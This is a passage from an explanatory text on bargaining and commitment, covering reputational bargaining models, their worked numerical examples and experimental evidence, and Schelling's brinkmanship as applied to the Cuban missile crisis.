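Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. In a joint statement the next day, each government agreed to remove the 91 percentage points of tariffs it had added after the opening round and to suspend another 24 for 90 days. The United States cut its rate by 115 points even though China had not withdrawn its retaliation first, as Trump had demanded in April. China made the same cut, agreed to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures, and accepted a remaining American tariff of 30%, although it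 had called for complete cancellation.

The agreement made it easier for both governments to back down. Because the cuts were equal, each government could present its own concession as made in return for the other's, and because the higher tariffs were only suspended for 90 days, both could still threaten to restore them. This is consistent with Dutta's assumption that a new round of talks makes backing down easier. It is also consistent with the commitments having weakened as trade fell, and with Tatur's account, in which the highest rates were opening positions that neither side expected to keep.

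It is impossible to tell from a single case which of these explanations is right, because nobody outside the two governments could observe their revoking costs or the worst terms they would have accepted. Economic damage, turmoil in financial markets and China's restrictions on rare-earth exports could have caused the same retreat even if both leaders had been able to break their word without penalty. The equal cuts are also poor evidence of equal bargaining power. The American tariff was higher both before and after Geneva, the two economies depended on each other to different degrees, and the agreement was a truce that left most of the dispute for later talks.

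## The value of being thought obstinate

Neither government in the tariff dispute could be sure how much the other would lose by giving way. A bargainer can benefit from such doubt. Suppose an employer thinks there is a small chance that a union's leaders will never accept less than they asked for, perhaps because their members would remove them. Leaders who are free to accept less can then hold out too, hoping the employer will mistake them for leaders who are not.

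*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds a theory of bargaining on the possibility that an opponent really is obstinate (an "obstinate type"). A bargainer's reputation is the probability the opponent assigns to that bargainer being obstinate. The reason for the obstinacy does not matter, so a leader's fear of audience costs would have the same effect as a stubborn temperament.

### When only one side might be obstinate

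*Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field by Fanning and Wolitzky (2022), explains the simplest case, which appears in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A is an obstinate type who demands 80, while B is certainly flexible. If A is flexible, A makes the same demand. B can accept 20 now or hold out in the hope that A will soon ask for less.

B loses something by waiting, so B will hold out only if A seems fairly likely to give way soon. Each time A doesn't give way, B has more reason to think A is obstinate. Eventually B is convinced and accepts 20.

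B gives in much sooner than that. Shortly before the date when B would be convinced, a flexible A has good reason to hold on a little longer, so B should wait through those last days only if A is very likely to give way during them. The same applies to the days before, and so on back to the start. But the chance that A ever gives way cannot exceed 99%, which leaves room for only a few such periods. If the sides can make offers often enough, B accepts almost at once and A gets close to 80, even if A is the less patient of the two.

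This result also explains what happens when both sides might be obstinate. If A lowers its demand, it reveals that it is flexible, while B may still be obstinate. A is then in the same weak position as B in the first example, and must accept B's terms almost immediately. Abreu and Gul proved that this holds whatever the rules about who makes offers and when, as long as both sides can make them frequently. Each flexible side therefore chooses only how long to pretend to be obstinate, so the two are in a war of attrition.

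### How fast each side gives way

Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 70. Each is obstinate with probability 1%, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If B yields, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If A yields, B gets 70 and A gets 30.

In equilibrium, neither side knows when the other will yield, and each flexible side is indifferent between yielding now and waiting a little longer. For A, yielding is worth 30, so delay costs it 10% of 30, or 3 a year. If B yields first, A gains an extra 30. The two balance if B yields at a rate *λ*(B) such that:

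30 × *λ*(B) = 0.10 × 30, so *λ*(B) = 0.10 a year

For B, yielding is worth 40, so delay costs it 4 a year. B also gains 30 if A yields first. A must therefore yield at a rate *λ*(A) such that:

30 × *λ*(A) = 0.10 × 40, so *λ*(A) = 0.133 a year

In general, if A and B demand fractions *a* and *b* of the surplus and discount at rates *r*(A) and *r*(B), the rates are:

*λ*(A) = *r*(B)(1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1)

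*λ*(B) = *r*(A)(1 − *b*)/(*a* + *b* − 1)

A has the more modest demand and yields faster, which helps A's reputation for obstinacy. Obstinate types never yield, so the faster flexible types yield, the more likely anyone still holding out is obstinate. A's reputation starts at 1% and grows at 13.3% a year, so it reaches 100% after ln(100)/0.133, or about 34.5 years. B's would take 46 years from the same starting point.

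The two reputations have to reach 100% at the same time. If A's got there first, a flexible B would give up at that moment. A flexible A would foresee this and stop yielding shortly beforehand, and B would then have no reason to wait. Starting from 1%, B's reputation would reach only 31.6% after 34.5 years, so B makes up the difference by yielding immediately with probability 1 − 0.316, or about 68%. If B does not yield then, its reputation rises to 3.2%, which is just high enough for it to reach 100% when A's does.

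| Years after the demands | A's reputation | B's reputation | Chance that the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after B's chance to yield) | 1% | 3% | 32% |
| 10 | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 55% | 64% | 0.03% |
| 34.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |

Of the disputes that B doesn't end at once, half are over within three years. Only one in 10,000 lasts for ever, which happens when both sides really are obstinate. The unit of time is arbitrary. If both sides lost 10% a day from delay, the same figures would apply in days, and the loss could also come from a continuing risk of disaster.

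A gets 60 if B yields at once, which happens with probability 0.684. Otherwise A is indifferent between yielding and fighting on, so it expects 30. Its overall expected payoff is 0.684 × 60 + 0.316 × 30 = 50.5. B expects 40, since it would do equally well by yielding at once. Together they expect 90.5 of the 100 at stake, and delay destroys the other 9.5.

### Why the more moderate demand wins

In the next table, B's demand stays at 70 and A's changes. Each side is assumed to have a 1% chance of being obstinate, whatever it demands.

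| A's demand | Who may yield at once | A's average | B's average | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B, 90% | 39 | 60 | 1 |
| 50 | B, 84% | 46.8 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 60 | B, 68% | 50.5 | 40 | 9.5 |
| 65 | B, 48% | 46.9 | 35 | 18.1 |
| 70 | Neither | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | A, 78% | 30 | 59.2 | 10.8 |
| 90 | A, 95% | 30 | 67.2 | 2.8 |

A does best by asking for about 60. If A matches B's demand of 70, neither side has an advantage and delay wastes 40 units. If A asks for more than B, it has to yield at the start. In Dutta's model, the more moderate demand was also better, but because an extreme demand left the opponent nothing worth retreating to.

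B can use the same tactic. If A demands 60, B would average about 46 by asking for 52, but only 40 by asking for 70. The economist Shinsuke Kambe worked out what happens when both sides do this in a 1999 variant of the model, in which bargainers start out flexible, choose their demands and may then become committed to them. In equilibrium, the two reputations would take equally long to grow to certainty, and the two demands add up to exactly 100, so the sides agree immediately. If the sides are alike, each asks for 50.

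If the two sides differ, the stronger one gets more. If they are equally patient but A has a 10% chance of becoming committed and B has a 1% chance, A gets 67. If the chances are one in a million and one in ten million, A is still ten times as likely to be committed but gets only 54. Because reputations grow exponentially, a tenfold head start saves the same amount of time in both cases, and that time matters less in a longer contest. Patience has a more constant effect. If the chances of commitment are equal but B discounts at 10% a year and A at 5%, A gets 67 however small those chances are.

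### When obstinacy is rare

In the example with demands of 60 and 70, A's advantage grows as obstinate bargainers become very rare, although one might expect a reputation for obstinacy to matter less then.

| Chance that each side is obstinate | Chance that B yields at once | A's average | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| 1% | 68% | 50.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 54.7 | 5.3 |
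| One in a million | 97% | 59.1 | 0.9 |

When both reputations start very low, they have further to grow, so the difference in their growth rates has more time to take effect. B falls so far behind that it almost always has to yield at the start.

Abreu and Gul also allowed many obstinate types, each with a different fixed demand. As obstinacy becomes very rare, delay disappears. If there are enough types to imitate, the division then depends only on patience. Two equally patient sides get half each, and if B is twice as impatient as A, A gets two thirds. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had derived the same shares in 1982 from a model with no obstinate types, in which the sides take turns making offers. Abreu and Gul's result is more general because it doesn't depend on the order of the offers.

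Imitating an obstinate type no longer helps if the opponent can get more by leaving than by conceding. Suppose obstinate types demand 80 of a surplus of 100, two flexible sides would split it evenly, and either side can walk away and get 30. A side convinced it faced an obstinate opponent would leave, because conceding would give it only 20. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that the sides then have no reason to build a reputation for obstinacy and agree on the even split at once. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that this criticism applies mainly when the available types are few and aggressive. If one side can imitate a type that asks for 60, the other is better off accepting 40 than leaving with 30.

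Deadlines affect when the sides agree. In a 2016 model by Fanning, the surplus disappears at an uncertain moment within a fixed period. The sides agree either at the start or near the end, because they lose little by waiting in between, and sometimes they never agree. A coming event can also delay agreement. If an election will show which of two parties in a divided legislature suffers more from deadlock, each may make an aggressive demand and wait for the result. A compromise would benefit both, but a party that proposed one would improve the other's prospects and so give the other more reason to wait.

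### What a bargainer can guarantee

These predictions require each side to know how likely the other is to be obstinate and to have correct expectations about what it will do. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asked what a bargainer could secure without these assumptions. Suppose A announces a plan of demands, and all it knows is that B is rational and believes with probability at least *ε* that A is committed to the plan. A can then guarantee itself this share of the surplus:

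*u* = 1/(1 + ln(1/*ε*))

The guarantee is 30% if the chance of commitment is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7% if it is 1 in a million.

To secure this much, A has to demand *u* at the start and then raise its demand at the discount rate to compensate itself for any delay. With a 1 in 10 chance and a discount rate of 10% a year, A would demand 30 at first, 50 after five years, and the whole surplus after twelve. Some real claims also grow with delay. In most American states, people who win damages for an injury also receive interest for the time before the judgment, and unions sometimes demand pay for the days they were on strike.

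The formula comes from the belief of B's that is worst for A, which is that A will suddenly hand over the whole surplus unless A is truly committed. Let *D* be A's current demand as a fraction of the surplus, and *r* the discount rate. By waiting, B loses *r*(1 − *D*) in interest on A's offer and *rD* because A's demand is rising, a total of *r*. B would gain *D* if A gave in completely, so it waits only if it thinks A will give in at a rate of at least *r*/*D*.

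While A holds firm, its reputation grows at that same rate. Added up over the time that the demand takes to rise from *u* to 1, the growth comes to (1 − *u*)/*u*. A's reputation therefore rises from *ε* to certainty in that time if:

(1 − *u*)/*u* = ln(1/*ε*)

Solving for *u* gives the formula. B must accept by then, and whenever it does, the higher demand has made up for A's wait.

The guarantee is nearly the same when both sides may become committed, if the opponent's chance of commitment is small. But the guarantee leaves most of the division open. If each side has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being committed, each can count on about 13, and Wolitzky's assumptions don't determine who gets the other 74.

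### When obstinate bargainers choose their own demands

In Abreu and Gul's model, an obstinate type has a fixed demand and no choices to make, but real leaders who can't back down usually choose their own demands. In January 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, publicly committed herself to leaving the European Union's single market and customs union. She had a better idea than her European counterparts of how much a retreat would damage her politically at home, and she could take that into account before she spoke.

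In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), obstinate bargainers choose their initial demand but never concede afterwards. The model then no longer gives clear predictions, because if obstinacy is rare enough, two equally patient bargainers who behave alike can each end up with any average payoff between 0 and 50.

In one example, each side is obstinate with probability 10%, and everyone asks for either 33 or 80. Flexible bargainers choose 33 about 38% of the time and obstinate ones 23% of the time. If both ask for 33, they agree at once and get 50 each. If one asks for 33 and the other for 80, the one who asked for 80 gives way immediately about 72% of the time. If both ask for 80, a long war of attrition begins. A flexible bargainer gets 37 on average and an obstinate one 36.

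Other pairs of demands can be equilibria too. When obstinacy is very rare, each side's expected payoff is about 41 if the usual demands are 33 and 80, 14 if they are 10 and 95, and almost 50 if they are 49 and 99. These payoffs differ only because the bargainers' expectations differ.

These expectations survive when everyone assumes that a bargainer who makes an unexpectedly high demand must be flexible. Nobody yields to such a demand, so even obstinate bargainers keep to the usual ones. Abreu and Gul's obstinate types can't respond to this pressure and keep making their fixed demands, so there is always some chance that those demands are genuine.

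Holding out may even be a sign of flexibility. In another example, where half of all bargainers are obstinate, the obstinate ones ask for 33 and the flexible ones for 80. The obstinate bargainers ask for less because a clash is more dangerous for someone who can't back down. The only long disputes are between two flexible bargainers.

The objection has limits. If some people can only demand exactly half, then as obstinacy of every kind becomes rare, all the equilibria in which both types make the same demands approach an even split. The ultimatum experiments suggest that such people exist. But Sanktjohanser shows that many outcomes can remain possible when obstinacy is more common. If nearly everyone is obstinate, bargainers who behave alike either agree on half at once or lose almost everything.

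A reputation for softness can also cause conflict. Kambe (2013), in *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, studies a bargainer who may give in at the first sign of disagreement. Suppose A speaks first and has a 20% chance of being soft enough to accept anything. If nobody gives in, each side loses 2 to formal talks, which settle on the more modest of the two demands. A asks for about 56, and B demands everything in case A is soft. If A is not soft, it ends up with about 54, compared with 51 if B had known this beforehand. B averages 54 instead of 49. A loses out only when it is soft, because it then gets nothing.

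### Intransigence among three parties

When three parties bargain, one party's refusal to concede affects which of the others can form an agreement. Brams and Doherty (1993), in *Intransigence in Negotiations*, modelled negotiators who rank the possible outcomes, including impasse, and gradually retreat to fallback positions to prevent something worse. They found that a party generally benefits from being unwilling to retreat. Greater size also helps, but intransigence is powerful without it. An intransigent party can defeat a Condorcet alternative, an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

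This can happen when three parties decide by majority vote. Party 1 wants option X, party 2 wants Y and party 3 wants Z. Y is the second choice of parties 1 and 3, so it would beat either of the other options in a straight vote. If everyone accepts a second choice, Y wins. But suppose parties 1 and 3 would both rather have no agreement than give up their first choice. Party 2 must now choose between X, Z and impasse. If it prefers X to Z, X wins, although parties 2 and 3 both prefer Y to X.

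Party 1's refusal works here only because party 3 also refuses. If party 3 were willing to accept Y, it and party 2 could outvote party 1. There are only three fixed options, so the parties can't compete for a place in the majority by asking for slightly less, as parties can in Miettinen and Vanberg's model of majority rule.

### Why obstinacy survives but does not take over

The Hawk–Dove game shows why obstinate people needn't disappear, even though they sometimes lose the whole surplus by refusing to concede whatever the consequences. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the game to explain why animals of the same species often settle contests without serious injury. It has the same payoffs as Chicken, but each individual has a fixed way of behaving, and the more successful kind becomes more common.

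Suppose a population consists of hawks, who always insist on 80 as in the earlier game of Chicken, and doves, who always yield. They meet at random.

| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 47 |
| 60% | 32 | 32 |
| 90% | 8 | 23 |

Rare hawks mostly meet doves and do well, so their numbers grow until they mostly meet each other and do worse than the doves. The population settles at 60% hawks, the same as in the equilibrium where neither side knew what the other would do.

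Hawks and doves never adapt to their opponent. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, added flexible bargainers, who choose the best response but incur a penalty, possibly tiny, for being more sophisticated. This penalty is enough to keep some obstinate types in any stable population. If everyone were flexible and agreed on half, for example, a newcomer who always insisted on half would get the same deals without the penalty.

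Evolution also limits which obstinate types can coexist. In a stable population, a type that demands 70 must coexist with one that demands 30. Newcomers who demand 80 clash with both types and do worse than either. If there are no flexible bargainers, and two bargainers who each demand 30 split the surplus evenly, the game is Hawk–Dove with a smaller demand. As in Chicken with a demand of 70, 40% of the population insists on 70, and some meetings end in breakdown.

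Abreu and Sethi's result doesn't determine how aggressive the tougher type will be. A population with demands of 60 and 40 can be stable, and so can one with 90 and 10. The waste disappears only as both demands approach half.

### Evidence from experiments and markets

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model directly. Their subjects made simultaneous demands, then decided how long to hold out. In some sessions, subjects didn't know whether their opponent was another subject or a computer that would never give up a fixed demand. These subjects made the computer's demand more often than those who always faced another person, evidently because they saw the advantage of imitating an obstinate opponent. Some opened with a demand that conceded what the computer asked for, much like the complementary types in Abreu and Sethi's model.

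The details fit the theory less well. Many subjects asked for half instead of copying the computer, and disputes lasted longer than predicted. The experiment also could not show whether lowering a demand amounts to surrender, because subjects couldn't change their demands once the second stage began.

A 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf suggests that revealing flexibility does not mean losing. Pairs of subjects divided the chances of winning a prize, exchanging messages and offers until a deadline. If it did, small changes in the subjects' demands should have led to immediate agreement. They did not, and many agreements came just before the deadline, as in Fanning's later model. When the prize was worth three times as much to one subject, agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75% chance for the person with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings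 equal. When the prizes were the same, the subjects always chose equal chances. The demands people insist on therefore seem to come from ideas of fairness.

A 2020 experiment by Tom-Reiel Heggedal and two colleagues tested outside options with a design similar to that of Embrey and colleagues. Subjects who could leave for a guaranteed payment were less likely to imitate the aggressive computer, as Compte and Jehiel had predicted. But they left so often that the pairs were no better off overall.

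Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Sanktjohanser cites a 2020 study of eBay bargaining by Matthew Backus and colleagues, in which a significant share of negotiations ended in disagreement after a delay. This is hard to reconcile with a very low chance of obstinacy, because in Abreu and Gul's model bargaining fails permanently only if both sides are obstinate. A failure rate of 10% would require nearly a third of all buyers and sellers to be obstinate. But some negotiations may fail simply because no price would suit both the buyer and the seller.

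## Brinkmanship: threatening a risk instead of a certainty

A long strike or a tariff war is expensive, but both sides survive it. A nuclear war might destroy both sides, so a threat to start one is seldom credible. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an article on how nuclear weapons keep the peace, argues that a state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back only if its own existence were at stake.

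### Rocking the boat

Schelling called his way round this problem "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one says he will tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. She doesn't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, she has a reason to row. He only has to accept some risk of drowning, rather than choose to drown. He does have to rock the boat, because saying that it might tip over would not frighten her.

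Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often picture, where a leader can look down and decide whether to jump. Two opponents are roped together on the slope, and neither knows exactly where they will start to slip. Either one can put both in danger by moving further down, without having to jump.

The danger has to come from something the threatener does not fully control. A leader who says she may or may not retaliate, as she sees fit, admits she is still free to choose, and her opponent can guess what she would prefer. Schelling therefore thought it made sense to keep an enemy guessing about how events would turn out, but not about one's own motives. In his purest example, a box contains a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if it stops on certain numbers. Nobody can switch the box off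 until the opponent complies.

In real crises, false alarms, broken equipment, frightened officers and governments that misread each other take the place of the box. Schelling thought that a limited war could also frighten an opponent, even if the side that started it expected to lose, because it might grow into a general war. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded precisely because it was risky.

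Threatening a risk is especially useful for making an opponent do something, such as withdraw from a territory. A threatener who only wants to stop an opponent from acting can wait until the opponent acts before doing any harm. To force a withdrawal, the threatener often has to start the harm first and continue it until the opponent complies. No government would start a process that was certain to end in disaster, but it might start one with a 1% risk of disaster each week. The risk has to be small enough to give the opponent time to comply before disaster strikes.

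### The two limits on the risk

Schelling worked out how large the risk should be. Let *r* be the probability of disaster if the target of the threat holds out. Suppose the target gains 10 by holding out safely, loses 100 in a disaster, and gets 0 by yielding. Its average payoff from holding out is:

10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*

This is below zero once *r* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%, so any smaller risk is too weak to make the target yield.

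The threatener gains 20 if the target yields and loses 200 in a disaster. It gets 0 if the target holds out and nothing happens, the same as if it had made no threat. It also believes that one target in five will never yield. Such a target might value the prize more than the threatener thinks, might already have committed itself, or might never have received the message. The threatener's average payoff is:

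0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200*r* = 16 − 40*r*

The threat is therefore worth making only if *r* is below 40%. A threat of certain disaster has an average payoff of −24, compared with about +12 for a risk just above 1/11. Both threats work on the same four targets out of five, but the smaller one loses much less on average against the fifth.

If threats always worked, their size would not matter, because nobody would ever have to carry them out. Schelling contrasted threats with promises, which require the promiser to give something up when they succeed. A threat hurts the person who made it when it fails, so its best size depends on how likely it is to fail.

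| Chance that the target will never yield | Largest risk worth threatening | Average payoff from threatening certain disaster | Average payoff from a risk just above 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 9 | 18 |
| 20% | 40% | −24 | 12 |
| 40% | 15% | −68 | 5 |
| 60% | 6.7% | −112 | −3 |

If three targets in five will never yield, the largest acceptable risk is 6.7%, less than the 9.1% needed to make the other two yield, so no threat is worth making. With these stakes, threatening certain disaster is worthwhile only if fewer than 9% of targets will never yield. If that share is between 9% and 52%, the threatener can gain only by threatening a risk, and above 52% it should make no threat.

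Schelling pointed out that this assumes only two kinds of target, those who yield to a moderate risk and those who never yield. If targets differ by degrees, a larger risk persuades more of them. Suppose the risk needed to make a target yield is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. With the same payoffs for the threatener, a risk of 5% has an average payoff of −2.5, because three targets in four hold out. A risk of 20% makes them all yield, for a payoff of 20. A small risk can therefore be worse for the threatener than a larger one or no threat at all.

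### Raising the risk by steps

A threatener seldom knows how much risk each side will tolerate. *Brinkmanship*, a chapter in a game theory textbook, explains that leaders therefore start with a fairly safe step and gradually raise the risk until one side reaches its limit. The chapter compares this to playing Chicken in real time. Either driver can swerve at any moment, but the longer they wait, the more likely it is that swerving will be too late to prevent a crash.

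Political scientists define a side's resolve as the largest risk it would run rather than yield. In the example, both sides have the same resolve. The threatener has twice as much to gain as the target and twice as much to lose, so it too would yield rather than face a risk above 1/11.

Suppose each week of a crisis carries a 1% risk of disaster. By waiting another week, the target then loses 1 on average and the threatener loses 2. The target would gain 10 if the threatener gave way, so it should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance of the threatener giving way that week. The threatener likewise needs at least a 10% chance that the target will give way. If each side gives way with a 10% chance each week, both are indifferent between yielding and waiting, as in the earlier wars of attrition. About one crisis in 21 then ends in disaster.

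In the simple model, doubling the weekly risk to 2% would leave the overall danger unchanged. Each side would need a 20% chance that the other would give way, so the crisis would be about half as long. If disaster were ten times worse for both, each would give way ten times as fast, and only one crisis in 201 would end in disaster. These figures assume that both sides know the stakes and the size of the risk, which is rarely true.

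Schelling accepted that starting a risk the threatener can stop does not guarantee a win, because the target may stand firm and wait for the threatener to stop it. Starting the risk still improves the threatener's position if the target would otherwise have won by doing nothing.

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) argued that leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. Sending more forces may improve the chance of winning, but it can also make the crisis harder to control. He argued that standard accounts of brinkmanship, in which resolve matters a great deal and military strength hardly at all, do not fit these crises. In his model, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

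*Threading the Needle* (2025) applies the same trade-off to conventional threats against nuclear-armed opponents. It argues that such a threat needs a limited military option that can succeed without escalating the conflict further than the challenger wants. A small conventional operation may therefore put useful pressure on an opponent even if the challenger would never carry out a larger one.

### Threats in small pieces

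The Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London, had papers showing that Louis XV was secretly preparing to invade Britain. He threatened to reveal them unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. Publishing everything could have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries, so the king was reluctant to pay at first. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and vague hints about the rest. Each hint made it more likely that the British would look for the papers, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

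*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) uses this example to explain why a threat is more powerful if the threatener can carry it out in small pieces. Suppose war would cost an aggressor 50 and its victim 100 a year. If the aggressor can only threaten all-out war, carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, so the victim pays nothing.

Suppose the victim has been paying 90 a year and stops, and the aggressor can respond with a visible step that carries a 10% risk of war. The step costs the aggressor 5 a year on average, but leaves a 90% chance that the payments will resume, worth 81 a year. If the aggressor does nothing, the victim concludes that it will never act and pays no more. The aggressor therefore takes the step, and repeats it if necessary. A victim who expects this would rather keep paying 90 than face repeated risks of losing 100.

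Schwarz and Sonin conclude that a nuclear bomb may be less useful for extracting concessions than a conventional air force that could do as much damage a little at a time. They compare this to a manager who can punish workers only by firing them, and so has less power than one with a range of milder penalties. But in their model, the victim could end up paying almost any amount up to its full loss from war. In some equilibria, the aggressor takes a risky step every few years to remain believable, so war can happen even if the victim always pays.

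### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, photographs from an American U-2 spy plane showed that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and kept it secret for six days while he and his advisers discussed what to do. At first they considered only air strikes and an invasion. By 20 October the advisers favored a naval blockade by 11 votes to 6. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

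The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, and it gave Khrushchev time to retreat. But it also brought armed ships and aircraft close together, with orders that officers might misunderstand or ignore. Kennedy put the chance that it would lead to war at "between one out of three and even".

Both governments chose some of the risks and tried to limit others. Kennedy's civilian advisers wanted the Navy to set up the blockade closer to Cuba, give the Soviet government more time, and let obviously civilian ships through. The Soviet leadership stopped or turned back the ships carrying the most sensitive weapons and told its commander in Cuba to resist an attack by every means except nuclear weapons.

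*Brinkmanship* also describes several events that neither leader had chosen:

- Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. Their commander was away from his desk, and his deputy gave the order.
- Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, ordered his gunners to fire on all American aircraft over the island, and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order.
- Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.
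- General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's permission, so that Soviet radar would detect them.
- The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, despite instructions to be more lenient.
- The crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. Three officers had to agree, and one refused.

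The political scientist Graham Allison thought that such confusion made game theory a poor explanation of the crisis, because neither government behaved like a single player. According to the textbook chapter, however, the confusion made brinkmanship possible. Khrushchev could believe that Kennedy might lose control, even though nobody would have believed that Kennedy would calmly order a nuclear war.

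Some of the evidence fits this account. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. He had apparently noticed that the Navy was enforcing the blockade gently and that an influential American columnist had suggested such a trade, so he asked for more when the danger seemed smaller. The Americans then prepared to bomb Cuba within days, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles.

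But the Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The accidents of 27 October therefore cannot explain why it was ready to settle, though they may have made the final decision more urgent. American military strength may also explain its readiness. The Soviet Union is now thought to have had fewer than 20 missiles at home that could reach the United States, and Kennedy's advisers were planning an invasion of Cuba that Soviet forces would have struggled to stop.

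*Brinkmanship* also applies the two limits to the crisis, using rough guesses for the payoffs. On these guesses, Soviet leaders would yield only if the risk of war were above 60%, and the threat would be worth making only if the chance that they were hard-liners who would never yield were below 38%. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one third and one half. The chapter treats this as his estimate of the chance that the leaders were hard-liners, which would put him close to the point at which he should have given up. The two chances are the same only if a refusal by hard-liners was sure to lead to war.

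The 60% comes from assuming that nuclear war would be only twice as bad for the Soviet Union as withdrawing. In the chapter, war has a payoff of −10 for the United States and −8 for Soviet leaders willing to withdraw. If both figures were −100, a risk of about 6% would be enough to make those leaders yield. The limit on the chance of facing hard-liners would fall only slightly, from 38% to 34%. The model is therefore less useful for estimating how much risk Kennedy needed to create than for estimating how confident he had to be that Khrushchev could retreat.

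### The secret trade over Turkey

On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy made the Soviet ambassador a private offer. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles and bombers from Cuba and allow inspection. The United States would promise not to invade and remove its own missiles from Turkey after a few months. The offer on Turkey would lapse if the Soviet government mentioned it in public or linked it to the agreement on Cuba. Kennedy wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours.

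Giving up the missiles in Turkey did the United States little military harm. They were obsolete, and it already wanted to replace them with a submarine in the Mediterranean. A public trade would have done more harm. The Turkish government was likely to see the missiles as a matter of prestige, and as a firmer sign of American protection than a submarine that could sail away. Congressional elections were less than two weeks off, and Kennedy knew that a weak response would hurt his party. Keeping the trade secret let him avoid most of the revoking cost.

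A concession can also reduce the risk that a threatener needs to create. In the earlier example, suppose the threatener offers a concession that lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the target's by 5. The target now yields once the risk exceeds 4.5%, half the earlier threshold. The threatener's average payoff rises from 12.4 to 12.6 because it gains more from the lower risk than it loses by conceding. The overall chance of disaster falls from 1.8% to 0.9%.

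Kennedy's offer on Turkey may not have changed the outcome, since Khrushchev seems to have decided to back down before it reached him. Because the offer was secret, Khrushchev had less to show for his retreat. When the Soviet leadership dismissed him two years later, the Cuban venture was one of the main charges against him. People who knew only the public terms could easily conclude that Kennedy had won by firmness alone.

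### Misjudged risks and double escalation

The two-limit calculation depends on both sides knowing the risk. Suppose the threatener means to create a risk of 10%, but its officers are more aggressive than it realises, so the true risk is 45%. The threatener's average payoff then falls from 12 to −2. An error by the target can be just as serious. If the true risk is 10% but the target thinks it is 5%, the target holds out and the threatener loses 20 on average.

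Leaders learn little about the risk from surviving it. A peaceful ending was still quite likely if the chance of war was at least one in three, as Kennedy believed, and almost certain if the chance was one in 100, so one crisis cannot show which figure was closer. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, which is no safer for someone who has already survived a turn.

Small risks also add up if leaders keep taking them. In the original example, the threatener's best threat leads to disaster 1.8% of the time, because one target in five refuses and then faces a risk of about 9%. After ten such crises, the chance of at least one disaster is 17%. After 38, it is about 50%.

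The danger is greater when both sides create risks. If each creates an independent 10% risk of disaster, the combined risk is 19%, which is more than either would accept if it were sure the other would stand firm. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) therefore differs from earlier studies by modelling the Cuban crisis as a game in which both sides use brinkmanship.

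Baliga and Sjöström give two examples of wars that began in a similar way. In the 1750s the British and French governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River valley to support their claims to it. Local commanders then took actions that neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side felt able to back down. China and India moved troops into frontier areas where they had never agreed on a border, and the resulting incidents led to war in 1962. In both cases the governments had apparently wanted territory without a war.

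### Appearing mad

A leader might try to make a threat more believable by seeming irrational enough to carry it out, a tactic often called the madman strategy. In the two-limit calculation, this would raise the risk the target expects from holding out. But the target also needs to believe that yielding will end the danger. If a leader seems unable to control himself or his generals, the target may expect disaster whatever it does.

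Schelling gave an example of a risk that continues while the target is complying. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker can do so. The risk lasts longer if the person making the threat is slow to calm down or might demand something else.

In the next table, part of the risk remains even if the target yields. The payoffs are the same as in the original example, and one target in five still never yields.

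| Part of the risk that remains after yielding | Smallest risk that makes the target yield | Largest risk worth threatening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 40% |
| One quarter | 11.8% | 19% |
| One half | 16.7% | 12.5% |

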